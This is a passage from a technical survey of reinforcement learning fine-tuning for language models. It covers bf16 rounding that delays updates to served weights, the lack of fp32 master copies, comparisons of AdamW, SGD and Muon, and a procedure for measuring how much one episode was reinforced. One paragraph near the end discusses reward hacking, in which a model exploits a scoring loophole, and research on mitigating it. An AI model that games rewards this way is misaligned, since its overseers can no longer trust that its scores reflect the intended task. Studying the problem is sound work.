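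With AdamW, weight decay eventually balances this growth, and the norm settles over about 1/(2αλ) steps. For a learning rate α of 10⁻⁶ and a λ of 0.01, that is 50 million steps. A reinforcement learning run of a few hundred or a few thousand steps ends long before then, so its relative step stays nearly proportional to the learning rate.

The weight norm barely changes in such a run. Over 500 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, steady gradients would move each weight by at most 0.0005. If the weights have a typical size of 0.02, movement of that size perpendicular to the weight vector would lengthen it by only about 0.03%. Norm growth can make early and late steps very different in pre-training, but it hardly affects the comparison between them in a short reinforcement learning run.

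Amin, Chang and Khanna (2026), in *When Does Scale-Invariant Optimization Become Unstable?*, derive an exact rule for how schedules and decay change the relative step under SGD. From one step to the next, the two together multiply it by

B = (α_(t+1)/α_t) / [(1 − α_t λ)(1 − α_(t+1) λ)],

and growth of the norm then reduces it. For a constant rate of 10⁻⁶ and a λ of 0.01, B is about 1.00000002. Linear decay to zero over 500 steps starts with a B of about 0.998, a departure from 1 that is 100,000 times as large. The exact rule does not cover Adam, for which they derive a related version with a weaker effect from norm growth, and their experiments involved image recognition and language modelling without rewards.

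Differences in norm between parts of a network still affect comparisons between episodes. If two episodes cause weight changes of equal norm in different matrices, and one matrix has twice the norm of the other, the direction of the matrix with the larger norm turns only half as far.

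## Number formats: checking whether the update reached the model that acts

After the optimizer changes the weights, many reinforcement learning systems generate the next episodes with a rounded copy of them. The optimizer keeps the master weights in fp32, a 32-bit number format. A separate program, the sampler, holds the rounded copy, usually in the 16-bit format bf16, which takes half the memory. At learning rates around 10⁻⁶, a single update changes only about 1% or less of the weights in the rounded copy.

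### How far a weight has to move

A bf16 number has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent and seven for a fraction. The exponent selects a power of two, and the fraction divides the range from that power to the next into 2⁷ = 128 equal steps. For a weight w between 2^e and 2^(e+1), neighbouring bf16 values are therefore

2^(e−7)

apart. The usual conversion from fp32 picks the nearest bf16 value. A master weight that starts exactly on a bf16 value has to move half a spacing, 2^(e−8), before its served value changes. That distance is |w|/256 for a weight just above a power of two and falls to |w|/512 just below the next one. The common rule of thumb is that an update smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size does not show in the served copy.

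A weight of 0.02 lies between 2⁻⁶ and 2⁻⁵, so the spacing is 2⁻¹³, or 0.000122, and half of it is 0.000061. If the learning rate is 10⁻⁶ and Adam moves the weight by that full amount in the same direction at every step, the served value stays the same for about 61 steps. It then jumps by a whole spacing, which is 122 times the learning rate, and stays there for another 122 steps.

| Weight | Half the spacing | Full steps needed at 10⁻⁶ | Full steps needed at 10⁻⁵ |
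|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 0.0039 | 3,906 | 391 |
| 0.1 | 0.00024 | 244 | 24 |
| 0.02 | 0.000061 | 61 | 6 |
| 0.01 | 0.000031 | 31 | 3 |
| 0.001 | 0.0000038 | 4 | 1 |

A served weight takes much longer to change when gradients are noisy. If gradient signs are random, a weight is typically only about 22 learning rates from its starting point after 500 steps, so the served value of a weight of 0.02 would usually stay the same for the whole run.

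Rounding is most likely to keep a small update from reaching the served copy at the start of a run. Developers commonly release models in bf16, so every master weight starts on a bf16 value, as far as possible from the points where rounding would change the result. If the master weights were spread evenly between those points, a small step would push a few of them across, and the served copy would on average move as far as the master. Noisy gradients do spread the weights out, but so slowly that many short runs end before the spread is even.

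A falling learning rate adds to the problem. In the last 100 steps of a 500-step linear decay from 10⁻⁶ to zero, a weight can move by at most about 0.00001 if its steps do not exceed the learning rate. If a weight of 0.02 starts at a value the number format represents exactly, that is about a sixth of the movement needed to change its rounded value.

Rounding can also make equal weight updates have unequal effects on the served model. Suppose an episode moves two weights of 0.02 by one learning rate each. A weight in the middle of its rounding interval keeps the same served value, while the served value of a weight at the edge jumps by 122 learning rates, nearly all of it due to earlier episodes.

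### Why 99% of served weights stay the same at each step

Miahi and Belilovsky (2026), in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL*, measured how often served weights change. The study, known as PULSE after its method, used GRPO to train five models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters, on mathematics problems. Each run lasted 400 steps at a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶. About 99% of the gradient's entries were non-zero at each step, but about 99% of the weights kept the same bf16 value. The unchanged share stayed above 98% at every step.

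They attribute this to Adam, which limits how far a weight can move, however large its gradient. A typical step is no larger than about the learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁶, which is too small to change the served value of weights above roughly 256 times that, or 0.00077. Between 95% and 98% of the weights in the five models were larger than this. The measured share of unchanged weights was higher still, partly because changing gradient signs make many steps smaller. Miahi and Belilovsky calculate that, with the default decay rates, a step can be at most ten times the learning rate. Even a step of that size would not change the served value of a median weight that started in the middle of its rounding interval.

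An update that does not change the served value of a weight stays in the fp32 master weights, where it can combine with later updates until the served value changes. Miahi and Belilovsky therefore treat such an update as stored, and a low share of changed weights does not mean that the other updates are lost. The weight of 0.02 in the example changes its served value on only 0.8% of steps, yet over a long run the served copy moves as far as the master.

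The trainer can therefore send the sampler only the weights that changed. Miahi and Belilovsky did this in live runs over the public internet, where the average transfer was 108 megabytes instead of 14 gigabytes. The 7-billion-parameter models improved by about 50 percentage points on both mathematics and programming problems. Hugging Face's *Shipping a Trillion Parameters With a Hub Bucket* (2026) describes a similar method for TRL, the company's library for training language models. The method cut each transfer for a 0.6-billion-parameter model from 1.2 gigabytes to between 20 and 35 megabytes.

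### Evidence that the delay harms learning

The live runs show that a model can learn well despite the delay, but not whether it would learn better without the delay, because sending only the changed weights produces exactly the same served copy as sending all of them. Finding out requires a comparison with a sampler whose weights are not rounded in the usual way.

In *bf16 Rounding Silently Discards Most RL Policy Updates*, Gao and Gao (2026) trained a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ and found that only 0.4% to 0.5% of served weights changed per step. They estimate that the policy generating the episodes was 50 to 150 steps behind the optimizer.

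One test used 64 logic puzzles about islanders who either always lie or always tell the truth. A single optimizer step raised an fp32 sampler's score from 0.17 to 0.84, while a bf16 sampler was still at 0.19 after three steps. One small step can produce such a large gain because the changes in more than a billion weights can all make the rewarded answers more likely, and their effects add up. Adam's first step is especially effective because it moves every weight with a non-zero gradient by the full learning rate. If the test began from the released model, the bf16 sampler was also at its slowest to change. The result shows how much of an update's effect rounding can keep from the sampler, but the gap at a typical later step may be much smaller.

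### Rounding without a systematic delay

Gao and Gao's remedy, Fair Cast, changes how the trainer rounds the weights it sends to the sampler. Its default is stochastic rounding, which chooses between the two neighbouring bf16 values at random, with probability

p(upper value) = (master weight − lower value) / spacing.

Under stochastic rounding, if the weight of 0.02 moves up by 10⁻⁶ from a bf16 value, it has a 0.8% chance of being served as the next value up, so the average served value equals the master weight at every step. Any one weight may be off by almost a full spacing, which is more than under ordinary rounding, but the errors are independent and largely cancel across a large network. Ordinary rounding leaves the same weights off in the same direction for many steps, so its errors add up.

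Error feedback, an alternative to stochastic rounding, stores each weight's rounding error and adds it to the weight before the next rounding. Converting all 1.7 billion weights took 22 milliseconds with stochastic rounding and about 37 with error feedback, compared with at least 31 seconds for a training step.

Changing only the rounding made training fail. With error feedback, accuracy fell to zero in all four long runs. With stochastic rounding, a smaller model's score on school mathematics problems fell from 0.61 to 0.13 by step 19. The trainer was still computing probabilities from weights rounded the ordinary way, so the trainer and sampler were using different networks. The resulting difference in probabilities looked like a policy change, and GRPO's limits on probability ratios removed more and more tokens from the gradient.

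Fair Cast therefore also has the trainer compute its loss and gradient on the exact copy of the model that generated the episodes, then apply the update to the fp32 master weights. This step doesn't help by itself, because under ordinary rounding the trainer and the sampler already use the same rounded weights.

Gao and Gao compared the complete method, Fair Cast, with ordinary rounding in 25 pairs of runs, using the same seed within each pair. The models had 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, and the optimizer was either AdamW or Muon, whose updates have nearly the same size for every weight. Fair Cast finished more than one point ahead in 18 pairs, within a point in six and behind in one. The average gain was 6.1 points.

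That average depends heavily on one task, a logic puzzle about who lives in which house. With ordinary rounding, scores on it collapsed in all three runs, to a mean of 0.33, while three runs with Fair Cast ended between 0.62 and 0.70. A fourth run with Fair Cast fell to 0.34 near the end, and the 6.1-point average appears to leave it out. Without the house puzzles, the reported scores give an average gain of about 2.5 points across the other 22 pairs. Many of the individual differences are within the margin of error of about three points for a test of 512 problems. The consistency of the gains across pairs is better evidence for Fair Cast than the size of the average.

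The delay helped on one task, working out the rule behind examples of lists. With Fair Cast, the model had stopped showing its reasoning by step 29 and gave only short answers, and its score levelled off at 0.523. With ordinary rounding, it kept writing derivations of about 600 tokens and reached 0.668. Gao and Gao then restored a delay of about 20 steps by serving a running average of the master weights, and the score rose to 0.707 and 0.709 in two runs. A delay of about 100 steps gave 0.666. They mention two configurations in which removing the delay hurt performance but describe only this one, and they cannot yet predict which tasks need the delay.

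### Stored updates can still arrive too late

Miahi and Belilovsky are right that the master weights keep the updates, so "discards" in Gao and Gao's title is too strong for systems that have them. But a stored update affects episodes only once the weight reaches a rounding boundary. If later batches push the weight back before then, the update never affects an episode. Other updates may reach the policy dozens of steps late, after it has generated thousands of episodes without them.

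Gao and Gao's comparison, which is the more direct evidence, suggests that the delay usually does some harm, though the amount varies greatly between tasks. Their models had at most 4 billion parameters, so larger models could behave differently, and all the runs used one training implementation. On two further models, the difference between the rounding methods was within the noise.

### Why the usual check misses the lag

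Training systems commonly compare the probability the trainer assigns to each sampled token with the one the sampler recorded. This check detects differences between the two programs' calculations, but not the lag. The trainer usually computes in bf16 too, so it rounds the master weights to the same values the sampler uses. The two sets of probabilities then agree however far the master weights have moved.

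Detecting the lag requires comparing the served copy with the unrounded master weights. Gao and Gao logged the average absolute difference in log-probability per token, both for this comparison and for trainer against sampler. The difference between trainer and sampler stayed near 0.01 throughout training, while the difference between the master weights and the served copy grew to 0.10–0.16 on mathematics problems and to about 0.45 on the puzzles about liars. A difference of 0.45 means that one probability is about 1.6 times the other.

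With a lower learning rate, fewer updates reach the served copy, so the gap between that copy and the master grows. The change still looks like an improvement because the trainer and sampler agree more closely.

Computing the trainer's probabilities in fp32 makes the mismatch visible but can cause a different failure. Hugging Face's *Defeating the trainer-generator precision mismatch in TRL* (2026) describes a test that rewarded a small Qwen model for short responses. With an fp32 trainer, a bf16 sampler and a learning rate of 10⁻⁶, the model did not learn the task. At step 5, GRPO's limits affected 17.2% of tokens only because of the difference in precision, and 0.4% because the policy had changed. Tokens in the first group could lose their gradient even though their probabilities had barely moved in the served copy. Training worked when the limits were too wide to take effect, and also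 when the trainer computed in bf16. Using bf16 fixes this failure by making the trainer agree with the served copy, but it does not remove the lag.

Qi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16*, also blame bf16 rounding for the disagreement between trainer and sampler, and recommend fp16. Fp16 also has 16 bits, but ten of them are fraction bits, so its values are eight times as closely spaced. The weight of 0.02 would need about eight full steps instead of 61. Gao and Gao point out that this shortens the delay without removing it, and that fp16's smaller range makes overflow more likely.

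### Updates lost for good when there are no master weights

Some training programs save memory by not keeping an fp32 master copy of the weights. The optimizer then adds each update directly to a bf16 weight and rounds the result, so an update smaller than half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values is lost. For example, a weight of 0.02 would stay the same after a million steps of 10⁻⁶ in one direction, whereas with a master copy the bf16 weight is about to change after 61 steps.

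*Full-Weight VLA Fine-Tuning Without an fp32 Master Copy Silently Erases Most Updates* (Singh, 2026) studies this in robotics models that take camera images and a written instruction and output robot movements. Of the 12 open training codebases Singh examined, nine had a default or documented recipe without a master copy. Five of the nine train only small added matrices, at learning rates high enough for full-size updates to survive. The other four train full weight matrices.

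Singh then trained two models, SmolVLA and π0.5, to imitate recorded demonstrations, with and without fp32 weights. In the runs without them, rounding erased at least 79% of the updates to bf16 weights at every step Singh checked. The table gives the success rates on simulated tasks.

| Model and learning rate | Most weights in bf16, no fp32 copy | All trained weights in fp32 |
|---|---|---|
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁵ | 4.3% | 49.3% |
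| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁴ (default) | 59.3% | 69.5% |
| SmolVLA, 10⁻⁴, new plan every 10 actions | 88.4% | 92.6% |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5.1% | 80.9% |
| π0.5, 2.5 × 10⁻⁵ (default) | 89.0% | 97.7% |

The gaps are largest at the low learning rates, as the rounding rule predicts. They were hard to detect from the training loss. For π0.5 at the lower rate, the loss fell to 0.25 without the fp32 copy and 0.19 with it, although the model trained without the copy almost always failed and the one trained with it usually succeeded.

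Losing small updates acts somewhat like lowering the learning rate, and Singh did not test whether a higher rate would make up for it. At the low rates, even the models with fp32 weights were undertrained, which may exaggerate the gaps. The runs without the copy also kept Adam's moments in bf16, though Singh's simulation suggests this had little effect.

These experiments used no rewards, but the arithmetic is the same in reinforcement learning. In Hugging Face's short-response test, a model with bf16 weights and no master copy failed to learn at a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ but learned at 10⁻⁵. Without master weights, if an episode's contribution is too small to bring the update past half the spacing between adjacent bf16 values, the episode has no effect on that weight, then or later, except through its effect on Adam's moments.

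Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, found the same loss of updates when training a small language model on example answers and on pairs of preferred and rejected answers. Without an fp32 master copy, 36% to 99% of the weights never moved, depending on the learning rate. At the two lower rates, adding the master copy moved the model 1.5 to 14 times as far.

### What to log

The number format of the weights that the optimizer changes is the most important thing to record, because it determines whether small updates are delayed or lost. Checking it in the running program is safest. SmolVLA's default recipe seemed to keep the weights in fp32 when Singh read the code, but at runtime 96.6 million of the 99.9 million trained weights were in bf16 with no master copy.

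The log should also include the share of served weights that change at each step. The trainer can measure this by comparing the weights, rounded to bf16, before and after the step. Adam's moments predict these changes poorly. When Hugging Face tried, the predictions identified only about 30% of the weights that changed, probably in part because a change depends on how close the weight already was to a rounding boundary, which the moments don't include. Copying every weight at every step adds a lot of overhead, so Singh did it every 100 steps.

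A change rate of 1% can occur with or without master weights, so it doesn't show whether updates are being delayed or lost. It also doesn't show whether the changes helped. Hugging Face therefore computed the probabilities of the sampled tokens in bf16 before and after each optimizer step, and checked whether they had moved in the direction of the advantage. In the short-response test, log-probabilities moved by about 0.016 on average both in a run that learned and in one that did not, but the movement in the direction of the advantage was 5.5 times as large in the run that learned.

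Any test of what training did to behaviour should use the served copy, since the saved fp32 master weights can behave very differently. In one of Gao and Gao's runs with ordinary rounding, the served copy solved 59.8% of a set of programming problems at step 99, while the fp32 master solved 9.1%. The master contained many small changes that no episode had tested. Of nine such runs, five had a gap of at least 12 points at some checkpoint, and two still had one at the end. With Fair Cast, the master and the served copy stayed within three points in all 12 runs.

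## Comparing Adam with plain gradient descent: whether the optimizer changes what is learned

Adam changes how far each weight moves for a given advantage, but the model might learn the same thing anyway. Plain gradient descent is a natural control because its update, before clipping and rounding, stays proportional to the advantages. If Adam's rescaling and momentum had a large effect on learning, models trained with each optimizer should differ clearly. In the main comparison so far, the models scored about the same, although AdamW changed hundreds of times as many weights.

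### The scores

Mukherjee and colleagues ran this comparison to follow up their measurements of Adam's moments. They used GRPO to train two Qwen3 models, with 1.7 and 8 billion parameters, and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 35,000 mathematics problems. Besides AdamW and SGD, they tested RMSProp, which rescales each weight's gradient as Adam does but has no momentum, and SGD with momentum, which does not rescale gradients.

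The learning rate was 10⁻⁶ for AdamW and 0.1 for SGD. However, Adam's effective learning rates in one of these runs were mostly between 1 and 10, so SGD moved most weights less than AdamW did for the same gradient.

The table gives the mean score on five mathematics benchmarks and one science benchmark, with responses limited to about 3,000 or 8,000 tokens.

| Model and response limit | AdamW | SGD | SGD with momentum | RMSProp |
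|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, 3,000 | 55.6 | 55.8 | 47.1 | 57.5 |
| Qwen3-8B, 8,000 | 69.5 | 70.0 | 67.3 | 71.1 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 3,000 | 46.0 | 48.6 | 48.9 | 46.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, 8,000 | 58.2 | 56.8 | 57.7 | 59.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 3,000 | 29.2 | 29.4 | 27.4 | 29.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 8,000 | 27.6 | 29.6 | 27.9 | 28.4 |

SGD beat AdamW in five of the six comparisons, but never by more than 2.6 points. The gap was larger in programming, where only the 1.7-billion-parameter model was trained. With one attempt per problem, SGD's average over four benchmarks was 8.7 points higher. With ten attempts, its lead fell to 1.6 points, so the SGD model was mainly more reliable on problems that both models could sometimes solve.

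Scores were also similar with PPO, and in a 500-step GRPO run on 260 kinds of puzzle that become harder as the model improves. In the longer run AdamW finished slightly ahead, by 64.5 to 63.0 with responses of up to 16,000 tokens. With the 8,000-token limit, the individual scores average 57.7 for AdamW and 56.5 for SGD. (The paper prints 57.1 for AdamW, which does not match its own scores.)

SGD can fail if the learning rate is wrong. The 8-billion-parameter model reached similar final rewards at rates of 0.1 and 1 and learned less at 0.01, while training collapsed at a rate of 10.

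### How precise the comparison is

In the first row of the table, SGD with momentum is 8.7 points behind SGD, which is only weak evidence that momentum harms learning. The whole gap comes from two of the six benchmarks, both editions of the AIME, a mathematics competition with 30 questions a year. A single question is worth 3.3 points on each of these benchmarks and about 0.6 points in the mean, and the momentum model solved 17 fewer of the 60 questions. With the longer response limit it solved only four fewer, which suggests that many of its answers had been running out of tokens.

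RMSProp's lead over AdamW in the second row also comes from one AIME edition, on which it solved six more questions. Without that benchmark, RMSProp would be two points behind.

If we treat the questions as a random sample, the mean for Qwen3-8B has a standard error of about 2.4 points. The models answered the same questions, so some of this error cancels when we compare them. Still, most of the differences between AdamW and SGD are too small to rank them.

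Mukherjee and colleagues report no repeated seeds or error bars, so their scores don't show how much a second run with the same optimizer would differ. *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages* trained Qwen3-1.7B three times with AdamW in nearly the same way, with 35,000 problems from the same source, four responses per prompt and 272 steps. The standard deviation between seeds was 1.6 points on the 500-question MATH benchmark and 1.8 on OlympiadBench. A difference of two or three points between single runs on these benchmarks could therefore come from the seed alone.

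AdamW may also have been at a slight disadvantage, because Mukherjee and colleagues chose SGD's learning rate from five values but ran AdamW only at 10⁻⁶. *The Ephemeral Cost* found that the best AdamW rate for Qwen3-1.7B was 1.41 × 10⁻⁶, so the disadvantage was probably small in mathematics. The best rate for programming could be different, and the 8.7-point lead comes from one run per optimizer.

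The results are good evidence that SGD can train these models about as well as AdamW. They do not establish that SGD is better, and a real difference of two points in either direction could easily have gone undetected. No one seems to have published a direct replication with several seeds.

### How many weights changed

The two optimizers produced similar scores but changed the weights very differently. The table gives the share of weights that changed over a whole GRPO run and the effective rank of the change.

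| Run | Weights changed, AdamW | Weights changed, SGD | Effective rank, AdamW | Effective rank, SGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, mathematics | 8.7% | 0.01% | 88 | 26 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, mathematics | 8.9% | 0.06% | 88 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, programming | 8.0% | 0.06% | 88 | 24 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, adaptive puzzles, 500 steps | 13.3% | 0.16% | 87 | 26 |

Effective rank measures how many independent patterns make up the change in a weight matrix. Any matrix is a sum of simple patterns, each with a strength called a singular value. Mukherjee and colleagues counted how many patterns are needed to account for 99% of the sum of squared singular values. The figures appear to be percentages of the largest possible number. SGD's changes were concentrated in far fewer patterns than Adam's, though they occurred in all layers of the network.

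Mukherjee and colleagues suggest that rescaling and rounding together explain the difference in how many weights change. Adam moves more of the weights with small gradients far enough to change their rounded values. Results from the other two optimizers support this. In Qwen3-8B, SGD with momentum changed 0.01% of the weights, like SGD, while RMSProp changed 13.5%, more than AdamW. Rescaling therefore accounts for the difference, and momentum has little effect.

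This also makes it less surprising that so few changes were enough. Apart from rounding, SGD follows the gradient, so a small weight change of a given length gives the largest possible improvement on the current batch. Adam spreads its movement over many weights with small gradients, which adds little to the reward.

### Changes that the count leaves out

A weight counted as changed only if it had moved by more than 10⁻⁵. This threshold makes no difference for a weight of 0.02, because neighbouring bf16 values there are 0.00012 apart, so any change in the rounded value is larger than the threshold. But between about 0.001 and 0.002, neighbouring values are only 0.0000076 apart, so a weight can move to the next value and still count as unchanged. Smaller weights can move past many values and still count as unchanged.

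This matters most for SGD, because many of its changes should be in very small weights, where the threshold misses them. AdamW's effective rates imply typical gradients of 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶. If SGD's gradients were similar and their signs random, a learning rate of 0.1 would move a typical weight by 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 2 × 10⁻⁶ in 270 steps. That is too little to change the rounded value of a weight of 0.02, but a change of only 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ is enough for a weight of 0.0001.

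The 0.01% figure is the share of weights that moved by more than 10⁻⁵. The share whose bf16 value changed could be much larger, and nearly every fp32 master weight with a non-zero gradient probably moved a little. The gap between the optimizers is probably real, but its exact size depends on the threshold.

### Unchanged weights in ordinary runs

Researchers had noticed that reinforcement learning leaves many weights unchanged before anyone compared this effect across optimizers. *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared released models before and after training with seven algorithms, including some that learn from fixed sets of preferred and rejected answers. Under the same 10⁻⁵ threshold, between 68.5% and 96.0% of the weights were unchanged, compared with 6% to 15% after supervised fine-tuning. In one of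 the models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, 86% of the weights were unchanged after more than 8,000 steps.

The changes were not confined to particular layers, and the change in each matrix had over 99% of the maximum rank. This rank counts every pattern, however weak, so it can't be compared with the effective ranks in the table above.

They then repeated two runs, freezing all the weights that had not changed the first time. The new models scored slightly higher than the originals, and between 90.5% and 94.0% of their weights matched to within 10⁻⁵. All the weights matched to within 10⁻⁴, but that is a lenient test if the learning rate was near 10⁻⁶, since few weights would move that far in a few hundred steps.

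In two runs with different seeds, about 60% of the weights that changed in one run also changed in the other, compared with 37% expected by chance. Mukherjee and colleagues took this as a sign that the pretrained model contains a partly reusable subnetwork. They attributed the large number of unchanged weights mainly to training on text close to what the model already generates, and found that gradient clipping and the penalty for drifting from a reference model had little influence.

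Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Path Not Taken*, offer a different explanation. They replaced the fixed threshold with a test of whether the bf16 value had changed at all. In their example, a weight that doubles from 0.000001 to 0.000002 passes more than 100 bf16 values but counts as unchanged under the fixed threshold. With the stricter test, 36% to 92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning and 0.6% to 18.8% after supervised fine-tuning. The lowest figures for reinforcement learning came from ProRL-type runs, at least one of which lasted over 3,000 steps.

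In their account, each step of reinforcement learning changes the policy only slightly, which limits how far the weights can move. The structure of the pretrained network directs this movement away from its "principal weights", the largest entries in a simplified version of each matrix that keeps only its strongest patterns. Rounding to bf16 then hides the smallest movements. When Zhu and colleagues raised the learning rate, most of the apparent sparsity disappeared, which is strong evidence that the unchanged weights had been receiving updates too small to survive the rounding.

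### Where the explanations agree and differ

Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) and Zhu and colleagues agree that reinforcement learning needs only small changes to a pretrained model, and that the starting model influences where these changes appear. They disagree about the weights that seem unchanged. Mukherjee and colleagues describe most of them as untouched by training, while Zhu and colleagues argue that they receive small updates that rounding hides. The PULSE study found almost no zero gradients, which supports Zhu and colleagues. In their 2026 paper, Mukherjee and colleagues also give rounding a central role.

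Miahi and Belilovsky use the learning rate to connect the explanations. In their GRPO runs, rates above about 5 × 10⁻⁶ made training unstable, so reinforcement learning has to use lower rates, where most updates are too small to change a bf16 value. Supervised fine-tuning tolerates higher rates, so a comparison of the two methods at their usual settings is also a comparison of two learning rates.

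It is harder to tell whether the network's structure affects where changes appear, beyond the effect of rounding. Zhu and colleagues found that changed weights overlapped with principal weights less than chance would predict, and with small weights more. Rounding alone could produce much of this pattern, because principal weights tend to be large and large weights must move further before their bf16 value changes. Rounding could also explain why runs with different seeds change the same weights, since the same weights are small at the start of each run.

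To test the role of structure, Zhu and colleagues rotated some of the attention matrices in a 4-billion-parameter model, which altered individual weights but left the network's outputs unchanged. They then compared which weights changed in training with those that changed in an ordinary run. The overlap fell to chance level in the rotated layers but stayed high in the others. This shows that the starting weights determine where changes appear. But a rotation also changes which weights are small, so the result could be due to either the network's structure or rounding.

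Rotating the weights also rotates the gradient. With exact arithmetic, the original and rotated networks would therefore behave identically at every step of plain gradient descent, even though different individual weights would move furthest in each. The pattern of weight changes thus depends partly on the coordinates used to represent the weights.

Zhu and colleagues provide other evidence for the structural account that relies less on counting. They found that reinforcement learning barely altered the strongest patterns in each weight matrix, while supervised fine-tuning altered them much more, even when the two methods had reached similar mathematics scores. In their tests, PiSSA, a version of LoRA that trains those patterns, did no better than ordinary LoRA and often collapsed earlier at high learning rates.

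### Muon in reinforcement learning

Muon changes the gradient even more than Adam does. It makes all the singular values of each weight matrix's momentum roughly equal, so weak patterns in the momentum move the weights about as much as strong ones.

*The Ephemeral Cost* compared Muon with AdamW using three seeds and a separately tuned learning rate for each optimizer. On Qwen3-1.7B, AdamW scored 77.8 on the MATH benchmark and Muon scored 78.2. On OlympiadBench, AdamW scored 40.6 and Muon scored 43.1. Both differences are within the variation between seeds.

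The weight changes behind these scores were on average 3.6 times as long for Muon as for AdamW, but their largest singular value was only about 60% as large. Stable rank, which is a change's squared length divided by the square of its largest singular value, was 17 for AdamW and 515 for Muon. By this measure, a few patterns dominate AdamW's changes. Their effective rank is still high, which could be because they also contain many weak patterns.

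Muon has failed in other runs. *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining* (Fan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) used GRPO to train the same Qwen model on mathematics problems. Accuracy rose with AdamW but fell to nearly zero with Muon. The paper found much noisier gradients in GRPO than in supervised fine-tuning and argues that Muon amplifies the noise. A modified Muon that suppresses weak patterns did better than AdamW. But *The Ephemeral Cost* trained the same model successfully with ordinary Muon, so the noise doesn't always make Muon fail. Differences in learning rate or implementation could explain the conflict.

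Ruan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Muon Help Agentic Reinforcement Learning?*, show how much step size can matter. They trained a 0.5-billion-parameter model on simulated household tasks, with five seeds per setting. At the higher of two learning rates, the success rate late in training was 11 to 24 percentage points higher with Muon than with AdamW, depending on how the algorithm assigned advantages. But Muon's updates to the main weight matrices were about 3.5 times as large as AdamW's. In a further comparison, when they scaled Muon's updates to 0.8 times the size of AdamW's, late success was 26%, compared with 38% for AdamW and 66% for Muon at full size.

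The scaling also altered how Muon distributed its weight changes across layers, so the overall size of those changes may not explain the whole drop. AdamW could not simply take larger steps, because it lost nearly all its success on these tasks at learning rates of 5 × 10⁻⁶ and above. The choice of optimizer can therefore affect performance by determining how large the steps can be before training fails.

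### Counting changed weights as a measure of reinforcement

The number of changed weights is a poor measure of how strongly training reinforced successful behaviour. AdamW changed hundreds of times as many of Qwen3-8B's weights as SGD did, yet the models' mean scores differed by half a point or less. The count also depends on the number format, the threshold for counting a weight as changed and the sizes of the starting weights, none of which has much to do with how well an episode scored.

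The total length of the weight change avoids the problems with thresholds but is not much better for comparing optimizers. Muon's change was more than three times as long as AdamW's for a similar score. *The Ephemeral Cost* found that forgetting of other skills was more closely related to how far the output probabilities had moved from the starting model's than to the size of the weight change, although the relationship was inconsistent for the Qwen models.

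Two models with similar accuracy may have learned different things. With each optimizer at its best learning rate, Muon moved the output probabilities of both Qwen models further from their starting point than AdamW did, even though the mathematics scores were similar. Mukherjee and colleagues compared AdamW and SGD only on accuracy, so the resulting models could still differ in how they reach answers, how they behave on unfamiliar tasks, or how readily they exploit a mistake in the scoring.

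There appears to be no published test of whether the choice of optimizer affects reward hacking, in which a model earns reward through a shortcut instead of doing the intended task. Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) provide the closest evidence in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*. They found that the main directions of the weight changes shifted much more in runs with reward hacking than in clean runs, and that restricting the gradients to directions from a clean reference delayed the hacking. Optimizers also alter the direction of the weight change, so they might affect hacking. Testing this would require training the same model with AdamW and SGD on tasks with a known loophole, using several seeds, and comparing how often each model exploits the loophole at the same level of reward.

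## Estimating how much one episode was reinforced

The most direct way to measure how much an optimizer step reinforced an episode is to repeat the step without that episode and compare the two resulting policies. This requires the weights and optimizer state from just before the step. The measurement can be accurate for a single step, but estimates of an episode's effect on the finished model are much less reliable because that effect also depends on all the later steps.

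### The measuring procedure

1. Choose what to measure. Assigned credit is simply the advantage, while weight change and behaviour change require the remaining steps.
2. Just before the optimizer step, save the weights, both of Adam's moments and the step count. Log the learning rate, Adam's settings, the gradient's length before clipping, and each episode's advantage and loss weight (for example, one over the batch size).
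3. Compute the episode's gradient contribution in a separate backward pass and multiply it by the clipping factor.
4. Multiply each entry by the learning rate and by the newest gradient's coefficient in the first moment, then divide it by Adam's denominator for that weight. This gives the episode's immediate share of the weight change.
5. Compute the log-probability of the episode's actions before and after the step, using the served copy of the weights.
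6. Restore the saved state, repeat the step without the episode and compute the log-probability again. The difference between the two results after the step is the episode's own effect.
7. Repeat the comparison on other prompts and at later checkpoints.

For a 1.7-billion-parameter model, the fp32 weights and moments take up about 20 gigabytes, and each episode's gradient another 7, so it is easiest to choose a few steps in advance. Starting from an empty optimizer state would save space but measure a different update, since Adam's first step moves nearly every weight by the full learning rate.

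In GRPO, there are two ways to remove an episode. Keeping the other advantages fixed isolates the effect of the episode's own gradient. Recomputing them shows what would have happened if the model had never written the response. Suppose only one of eight responses is right, and that response is removed. If the other advantages stay fixed, the seven wrong responses keep advantages of about −0.38. If the trainer recomputes them, the seven rewards are equal, so every advantage becomes zero and the group no longer provides any signal. In both cases the repeated step needs a new clipping factor, because a large gradient from the removed episode may have caused clipping to shrink the other gradients.

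The episode's contribution to the weight change is a vector with one entry per weight. Its share, a single number, is the dot product of that vector with the whole update, divided by the update's squared length. The shares of all the episodes, momentum and any other terms add up to 1. Momentum can have by far the largest share when successive gradients are nearly perpendicular.

Repeating the original optimizer step without removing anything shows how much the result varies because of rounding and the order of the GPU's calculations. An effect no larger than that variation is not evidence of reinforcement. If the log-probability of similar responses rises just as much on the unrelated prompts tested at the end of the procedure, the optimizer step probably strengthened something general, such as a style of writing.

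### The change in an action's log-probability

Let g_i be the gradient of the log-probability of episode i's actions. If the update is small,

change in log-probability ≈ g_i · update.

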